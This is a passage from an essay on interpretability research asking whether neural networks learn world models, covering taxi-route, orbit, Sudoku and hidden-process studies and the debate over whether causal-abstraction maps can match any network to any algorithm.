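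On new journeys, the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. Nearly every move it predicted was legal. A linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's activations 91% of the time, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

However, legal moves are weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

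Their own test looks further ahead. It relies on a theorem from the 1950s, by John Myhill and Anil Nerode, which implies that two situations differ only if some sequence of moves is possible in one and impossible in the other. A network with the right map should therefore do two things:

- After two routes that end at the same intersection, with the same destination still to reach, it should accept the same continuations.
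- After two routes that end in different situations, it should pick out the continuations that are possible in only one of them.

Going north and then east may lead to the same corner as going east and then north. A network that accepts "north, north, west" after one route but rejects it after the other has not treated the corner as one place. In the main test, a network accepts a continuation if it gives every move a probability above 1%.

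Vafa and colleagues also forced detours. At each step, with a certain probability, they replaced the network's move with a random legal one, and the network continued from there.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Same place treated alike | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| True differences between places found | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Legal routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Legal routes, 1% of moves replaced | 69% | 99% |
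| Legal routes, 10% replaced | 8% | 100% |
| Legal routes, 50% replaced | 0% | 97% |

Finally, they tried to draw the map that a network's routes implied. Their program kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route would not fit the real streets. The map from the network trained on random routes had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. As a check, they took correct routes and added random errors at the same rate as the network's. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone did not explain the network's map.

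The best-known picture of an incoherent map comes from the network that handled detours well, so such a picture does not mean that a network will fail when a route changes. The low score for telling places apart is also partly due to the training data, because a network trained only on shortest routes can be expected to give a low probability to a legal street that leads the wrong way.

That excuse doesn't apply to the score of 0.10 for treating routes to the same place alike, since the best way onward from a corner doesn't depend on how the taxi got there. But the scoring is strict, because two routes fail the comparison if even one continuation falls just above the threshold after one route and just below it after the other. The detours are better evidence. A driver with a map can plan a new route from any corner, but the network trained on shortest routes usually could not, even when only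 one move in ten was replaced.

On the same test, the Othello network trained on random games did well, while the one trained on championship games, for most pairs of openings that led to the same board, failed to treat the two openings alike. In both cases, more varied training data went with a more coherent model.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

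F = G m₁m₂ / r²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's laws. They trained one on ten million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

They fine-tuned the network, training it a little further on a new task, and examined how it generalised from a few examples rather than looking for the force in its activations. Someone who already thinks in terms of Newton's law should need very few examples. The researchers gave the network 1% of the forces acting on the planets of our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

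They then fine-tuned it on thousands of other systems and used a program that searches for formulas to summarise the forces it predicted. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), does not include distance. When the program was instead given predictions from a simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

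A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path but does affect the force on it, so even a perfect understanding of the path would not be enough to predict the force. Vafa and colleagues largely avoided this problem. In the larger test, they supplied two known forces for each system. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces along each orbit so that the planet's mass dropped out, and the predictions were still poor.

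They also gave three language models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, ten of the 450 force values for each of five solar systems. Most of the predictions were poor, but nobody had told the models that the numbers were forces, and the sample was too small to show much.

The network that failed to find Newton's law may still have found the ellipse, which is all it needed to predict an orbit. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the ellipse and argued that the earlier network's design had hindered it from learning the force. That network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. Each token began training with its own random list of numbers, with nothing to indicate that token 3,000 was next to token 3,001. When Liu and colleagues tried to predict the coordinates from the tokens' learned numbers, R² was only 0.86.

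They trained new networks that received coordinates as ordinary numbers, and varied how many past positions each could use. With 100 positions, probes could read the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, probes could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The networks with longer histories made better predictions.

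A short calculation suggests why two positions favour the force. If r(t) is the planet's position, Δt the time between observations and a the acceleration due to gravity, then approximately

r(t + Δt) = 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + (Δt)²a

Suppose the sun is at (0, 0), and a planet moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in 0.2 units of time. Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). In the units of these simulations, the acceleration at that distance is 1, so gravity pulls the planet 0.2² × 1 = 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199). To predict well, a network given only two positions must compute this pull, whereas one given a hundred can fit an ellipse and continue it.

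This makes the two-position result less surprising than it looks. The pull is the difference between the predicted position and the straight-line one, so a probe may recover its direction from the network's input and output. Liu and colleagues also gave every sun the same mass, which the earlier study had not done, so a planet's position alone determined its acceleration. They relied on probes and did not repeat the fine-tuning test or alter the force inside the network. They have shown that a network's design affects which accurate description of an orbit a probe can find in it, but not whether the network uses that description.

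### Rows, columns and boxes

In Sudoku, each row, column and three-by-three box of a nine-by-nine grid must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer network on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. The network then solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

Kniazev and Fijalkow probed the Sudoku network's activations at the marker that follows the clues. The probes identified the digit in a given cell only about 80% of the time, but in the middle layers they detected with perfect accuracy whether a given digit was already in a given row, column or box. The researchers conclude that the network organises the puzzle by its constraints and not cell by cell.

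The network's internal code also reflects the rules of Sudoku. For each digit, the researchers trained one probe per cell to detect whether the digit could still go there, then compared the directions the probes found. Directions for cells in the same row, column or box had an average similarity of about 0.33, and those for cells that shared two of these had about 0.65. Directions for unrelated cells were nearly perpendicular.

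To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers altered its activations to indicate that the digit it was about to place was already in that cell's row, column and box. Its preferred move changed in 99% of cases. At the layer where the effect was strongest, about 73% of the new choices were legal on the original grid, so the alteration usually led the network to another legal move rather than disrupting its play.

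The contrast between constraints and cells is less sharp than their conclusion suggests. In some middle layers, probes also identified perfectly which digits a cell could still take. In the last layer, 91 units each respond when one particular cell has only one possible digit left. Switching off the units for one such cell lowered the probability of its correct digit by 0.59, with little effect on another such cell in the same puzzle. And the 80% figure comes from the activations at a single token. Later layers can still use the clues from earlier tokens, so the network doesn't have to copy every cell to that one.

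Even so, the network collects the information that determines its next move. A 5 in the top row matters mostly because it rules out other 5s. Vafa and colleagues found something similar when they took networks trained on Othello and fine-tuned them to report the whole board. The reported board was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the true one. They suggest that such networks tend not to distinguish between boards that have the same legal moves.

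Their other results limit this conclusion. A network with Othello training correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same kind of network without it. Legal moves alone would be a poor guide to the answer, so the trained network must have kept more information about the board than its next move required.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

The taxi's starting point and moves determine where it is. But often the evidence leaves the state of the world uncertain, and a good predictor has to keep track of probabilities. Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested whether networks do this (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024).

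One of their examples is a process that produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point has to work out where in the cycle the process is. If η is the observer's list of probabilities for the hidden states, then on seeing the digit x, an ideal observer replaces it with

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table that gives, for each pair of states, the probability that the process, starting in the first, produces x and moves to the second. The denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, so the new probabilities sum to one.

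Suppose the first digit is a 1. The fixed 1 always produces a 1, and the random digit does so half the time, so the fixed 1 is twice as likely to be the source. The observer should therefore assign a probability of two thirds to the random digit coming next. If the second digit is also a 1, it must have been the random one, and a 0 is certain to follow.

Different beliefs can lead to the same prediction. The observer should give 0 and 1 equal chances both before seeing any digits and after seeing "10". But if the next digit is a 0, an observer who had already seen "10" can be sure that a 1 will follow, while one who had seen nothing before the 0 should give a 1 only a two-thirds chance. A network that remembered only its prediction for the next digit could not tell these cases apart, so it would predict later digits less accurately.

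Shai and colleagues trained networks on two other processes. For the first, which has three hidden states, they plotted every belief an ideal observer could reach as a point in a triangle, and the points formed a fractal. A weighted sum of the network's 64 activations reproduced this pattern. The pattern held when they fitted the weights to a fifth of the data and tested them on the rest, but collapsed when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

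The second process produces two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. An ideal observer of this process can have 36 distinct beliefs, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between these beliefs (R² of 0.95), but matched distances between next-digit predictions much less well (R² of 0.31). The beliefs could be read only from all the layers together.

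These activations mirror the evidence about the process rather than its current state. Two histories can end in the same hidden state but justify different beliefs about it, and a good predictor should then treat them differently. A taxi's history determines its state, so treating two histories that end in the same state differently would be a mistake. Vafa and colleagues' first test therefore suits cases where the history determines the state, but it would be misleading for this process.

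Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the networks use these internal states to update their beliefs. The processes they studied also had at most five hidden states. For a board game or ordinary language, a network would not have enough activations to list a probability for every possible state, so it would have to compress them somehow.

### Scoring the networks

In July 2025, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* proposed a definition that makes these cases easier to compare. A network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a weighted sum, can turn its activations into a simplified description of the world. A robot vacuum cleaner would have one if its activations gave its position on a floor plan. Three further conditions exclude trivial cases:

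- Learned: no equally simple function could get the description from the raw input.
- Emergent: no equally simple function could get it from the output.
- Causal: the description helps determine some aspect of what the network does.

The researchers who proposed the definition doubt, for example, that anyone has shown that Llama-2 learned its map of places, because counts of which words occur together already contain some geographic information.

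None of the studies of taxis, orbits, Sudoku or hidden processes applied this definition, so most of the verdicts below are inferences from how the tasks work.

| Network | Proposed world model | Readable | Learned | Emergent | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | current intersection | mostly | probably | yes | untested |
| Orbits, 100 positions | the ellipse | yes | probably | yes | untested |
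| Orbits, 2 positions | the force | yes | unclear | doubtful | untested |
| Sudoku | digits in each row, column and box | yes | doubtful | doubtful | yes |
| Three hidden states | beliefs | yes | unclear | no | untested |
| Two digits and a comparison | beliefs | yes, from all layers | probably | yes | untested |

Only the Sudoku network has causal evidence for its world model, but that model may be the least remarkable. Adding up the clues that place a 5 in the top row shows whether the row contains one, and this is just a weighted sum of the input. The network also gives low scores to illegal placements, so the same facts may be readable from its output. For the process with three hidden states, the network's three output probabilities are weighted sums of the three beliefs, so they contain nearly the same information.

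The taxi network does surprisingly well under this definition for a system that could not cope with detours, because the definition covers only the current state of the world and leaves the effects of actions for later work. A network can encode which corner the taxi has reached and still be wrong about where the streets from that corner lead. Vafa and colleagues' tests detect this error, which a probe for the current intersection cannot find. No one changed the encoded intersection to see whether the network would then give directions from the new corner.

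## Untrained networks that can be matched to any algorithm

An observer who lists the cup robot's random patterns in the order of the cups creates a resemblance that the robot cannot use. Since the 1980s, philosophers have argued about a more extreme case, in which an observer finds a whole computer program in a rock. In 2025, researchers showed that something similar can happen with neural networks, even when experimenters test the match by intervening on the network.

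### A traffic light in a rock

Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state comes next. For example, a simple traffic light that changes once a minute, from green to amber to red and back to green, has three states.

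Suppose an observer watches a rock from 12:00 to 12:06. Putnam assumed that the rock is never in the same total physical state twice, because gravity and radiation from its surroundings keep altering it slightly. The observer can therefore group the rock's states by minute, with no state in more than one group, and label the groups s₁ to s₆. The observer then defines "green" as s₁ or s₄, "amber" as s₂ or s₅, and "red" as s₃ or s₆. Under these definitions the rock goes through green, amber, red, green, amber and red, as the traffic light would. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input, over any length of time.

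In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), the philosopher John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its molecules' movements had the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs. If so, learning that a brain runs a certain program would reveal nothing about the brain.

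### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam had matched the rock to only a single run. A traffic light's rule applies whenever the light is green. If rain had started at 12:01, the rock might have entered a state that the observer had never labelled. The rule may also cover inputs that did not occur. Suppose the light leaves green only when a pedestrian presses a button, and somebody pressed it at 12:00. If nobody had, the light would have stayed green, but the rock would have gone through the same states anyway.

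Chalmers then found ways around his own objection. He proved that any system containing a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input. The clock reliably goes through a fixed series of states, which makes the transitions reliable. The dial stays wherever someone sets it, and its unused settings supply spare states for the parts of the automaton that a given run never reaches.

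Matching a system to an arbitrary algorithm is harder when the algorithm takes inputs. But if the system already gives the right outputs, adding a dial and a record of all its past inputs is enough to make the match possible. With these additions, a device that answers 0 to everything would implement a program that works out whether each input number is prime and answers 0 regardless.

Chalmers's solution uses automata whose states have several parts, like the variables in a program. Each part must correspond to its own region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the program specifies, whatever combination of states they are in. An observer could still force a match if every region stored the complete previous state of all the regions. With three regions, though, the system would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times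 as large. Chalmers thinks that even this system should not count as running the program, but leaves open what further condition would exclude it.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended the weaker claim that every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run, the sequence of states the automaton goes through. Chalmers had already accepted this about the rock and denied that it was enough. For questions about representation, Chalmers seems right. Whether a system uses a state depends on what it would have done if the state had been different, and a single run cannot show this.

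### Swapping activations between two inputs

Experimenters can test Chalmers's requirement directly in a neural network by changing its activations. Under causal abstraction, the theory behind such tests, a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's states has the same effects as making the corresponding changes to the algorithm's variables.

One example is the small network from Geiger and colleagues whose units compare two numbers by subtracting one from the other. It receives two pairs of numbers, each 0 or 1. A pair matches if its two numbers are equal, and the network should output yes if both pairs match or neither does. The correct output is therefore yes for 1, 1 and 0, 0, where both match, and for 1, 0 and 0, 1, where neither does. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable per pair, for whether that pair matches, and outputs yes if the two variables are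 equal.

Two units handle the first pair and two handle the second. If a is the sum of the first two units and b is the sum of the other two, the network's output is

max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

where zero means yes. The experimenter proposes that the first two units carry the algorithm's first variable, with equal activations meaning that the pair matches, and that the other two units carry the second variable in the same way. To test this, the experimenter copies the first two units' activations from one run into another.

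| | First pair | Second pair | Units for first pair | Units for second pair | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 (yes) |
| Input B | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 (yes) |
| Input A after the swap | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 (no) |

The algorithm predicts this "no" because its first variable now indicates a mismatch and its second a match. The test is informative because the answer was "yes" for both of the original inputs. A different algorithm might store only the first number as its intermediate variable. If an experimenter mapped that variable to the same two units, this second algorithm would predict no change, because the first number is 1 in both inputs, and so it would fail the test.

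Experimenters repeat this with many pairs of inputs. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the algorithm.

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units. Experimenters therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. They swap some of these numbers and convert the list back into activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a way to train the map to maximize the score. Its maps were rotations, so each new number was a weighted sum of activations. These maps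 produced perfect matches for simple equality variables.

Chalmers had warned about this kind of freedom. If an observer can define each variable by an arbitrary function of the whole system, requiring the parts to be independent no longer excludes anything. The significance of a high score therefore depends on which maps experimenters allow.

### Perfect scores without training

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if every reversible map is allowed, a network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that solves the same task. The proof has five assumptions:

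- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite pieces of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Because each layer's activations identify the input, the map can look up the values that the algorithm's variables would have for that input. After a swap, it can convert the new combination of values into activations that make the later layers give the predicted answer. The map is like a lookup table with an entry for every input and every swap. Chalmers's trick with recorded inputs worked similarly, and here the second assumption guarantees that the activations record the input.

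The theorem proves only that such a map exists, and its last assumption excludes untrained networks. Sutter and colleagues tested experimentally whether such maps can be learned, and whether they can also match networks that cannot do the task to an algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues first trained small networks on a harder version of the equality task, in which each item was a list of four numbers. With linear maps, the match to the algorithm that checks both pairs was much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which might suggest that the network stores the results of those checks in its early layers. With nonlinear maps, the match was nearly perfect at every layer, so it no longer indicated a location. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues more generally that agreement under interventions does not settle where in a network a variable is represented. The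 most complex map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights. The rival algorithm, which stores the first item, scored only about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps still not being powerful enough.

They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm records in a single variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person's name. Only the two largest models learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps scored perfectly on untrained models of every size, and scored lower on the trained versions of the small models.

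An untrained model still cannot do the task by itself. Converting its activations and then back without a swap changes nothing, so the model still gives wrong answers. The map must have learned to find activations that make the random later layers produce the right name.

Training did reduce how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to do the task around step 3,000. A nonlinear map with eight layers matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. Linear maps came close only when the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance.

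### Linear maps and parasites

One response is to allow only linear maps, because if a weighted sum can recover a variable, the network's next layer could read it in a single step. But this assumes that networks encode features linearly, which is disputed. Some small recurrent networks store sequences in a nonlinear form that a linear map would miss, although in 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable stored this way in a large pretrained language model.

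Linear maps can also produce false matches. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, start with a deliberately absurd hypothesis, that a language model uses the gender of a sentence's subject to choose between "is" and "are". Suppose one activation, g, is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and nothing later in the network reads it. Another, n, is −1 for a singular subject and +1 for a plural one, and determines the verb. An experimenter could use the linear map

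(g, n) → (g, n − g)

For "The man next to the counter", both activations are −1, so the new numbers are −1 and 0. The experimenter replaces the first with +1, taken from a sentence about a woman, and converts the new numbers back to activations. The second activation is now 0 + 1 = 1, so the model continues with "are". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, although the only connection between them is the map.

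Sutter, Yao and colleagues found this false feature in a real model, Pythia-1B, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They found another while testing a much more plausible hypothesis, that Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers using a variable for carrying the one. Copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and the trained map was good at producing such changes. But when they removed the two directions the map relied on, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model may have compensated for the loss, but more likely it hardly uses those directions to add.

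The Othello experiments are less open to this objection. Their directions came from probes trained only to read the board, so no one had trained a map to connect what the network registers with what it outputs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out that a probe's direction could still steer the network by coincidence. But it would take many coincidences to produce the right legal moves after changes to so many squares, including on boards no game can reach.

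### Complexity, new cases and explanation

Researchers could instead allow any map but count its complexity against it, much as control tasks expose probes that are flexible enough to memorise answers. Sutter and colleagues doubt that there is a principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy, because the earlier debate about probes never settled how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. That is a good objection to any fixed threshold, but it has less force against comparisons. If a model needs an eight-layer map before training and an almost linear one afterwards, training has changed how the model organises the information, however heavily complexity is penalised.

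*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) avoids the question by fixing the map in advance instead of training it, so the map cannot learn the task. But this map keeps only some of the activations, so it will miss variables that do not line up with those activations.

Another test is whether the map works in new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on another set, the maps scored low. This is a principled reason to reject the match, because an algorithm for finding the recipient should work for any name. But the same maps had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so the new cases have to differ in a way that matters to the hypothesis. The test also doesn't exclude parasites, which worked on sentences and sums that the researchers had held back from training, because the two directions a parasite connects exist in the network for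 new inputs too.

Geiger and colleagues instead accept that a network implements any algorithm that some map matches to it, since anyone with the map could control the network as if it were running that algorithm. But they think most of these matches don't help explain what the network does. They imagine a child who can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If the child has learned the general algorithm and can tell up from down, the child should also be able to handle a pair of arrows. A match that relies on states foreign to how a system works gives no reason to expect such success on new cases. They cite evidence that variables found with linear maps can help predict how language models will handle altered versions of a task.

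This reply is the best because it gives a reason for the others. Simple maps and tests on new cases are worth requiring because they tend to find matches that predict something. The reply also quickly rules out the absurd hypothesis about gender, which wrongly predicts that a model left alone will write "the woman are". The carrying hypothesis is harder to reject this way, since any correct method of addition predicts correct sums. The evidence against it came from removing the supposed variable, and a score based on swaps does not include that test.

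### Is the algorithm in the observer's eye?

Searle expected someone to tighten the definition of computation enough to exclude his wall. He thought this would not help, because computational states are "assigned to the physics" rather than discovered in it. Chalmers answered that an observer can choose which of several automata to describe, but whether a system implements a given one is objective.

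The theorem weakens Chalmers's answer. If all maps are allowed, the trained network still objectively implements the equality algorithm, but this is as uninformative as the fact that a doorstop has a model of its door, because the network also implements every other algorithm for the task.

The experiments do not support Searle either. Once an experimenter has chosen a class of maps, their scores depend on the network, and trained and untrained networks produce different scores. The choice of maps need not be arbitrary, because some correspond to operations the network's later layers can perform. A claim that a network uses a certain variable can therefore be wrong, as the carrying hypothesis probably was.

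The observer has more influence over what counts as an error. Suppose a network trained on the equality task treats one particular pair of different shapes as the same. An algorithm with this exception written into it would match the network perfectly, so under that description the network makes no error. To call the answer a mistake, an observer has to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it matches less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons for doing so. Simpler algorithms may better predict behaviour in new cases, or a larger system may treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it. The second reason does not depend on the observer's preferences, and it applies to the network as long as training continues to adjust its weights after wrong answers.
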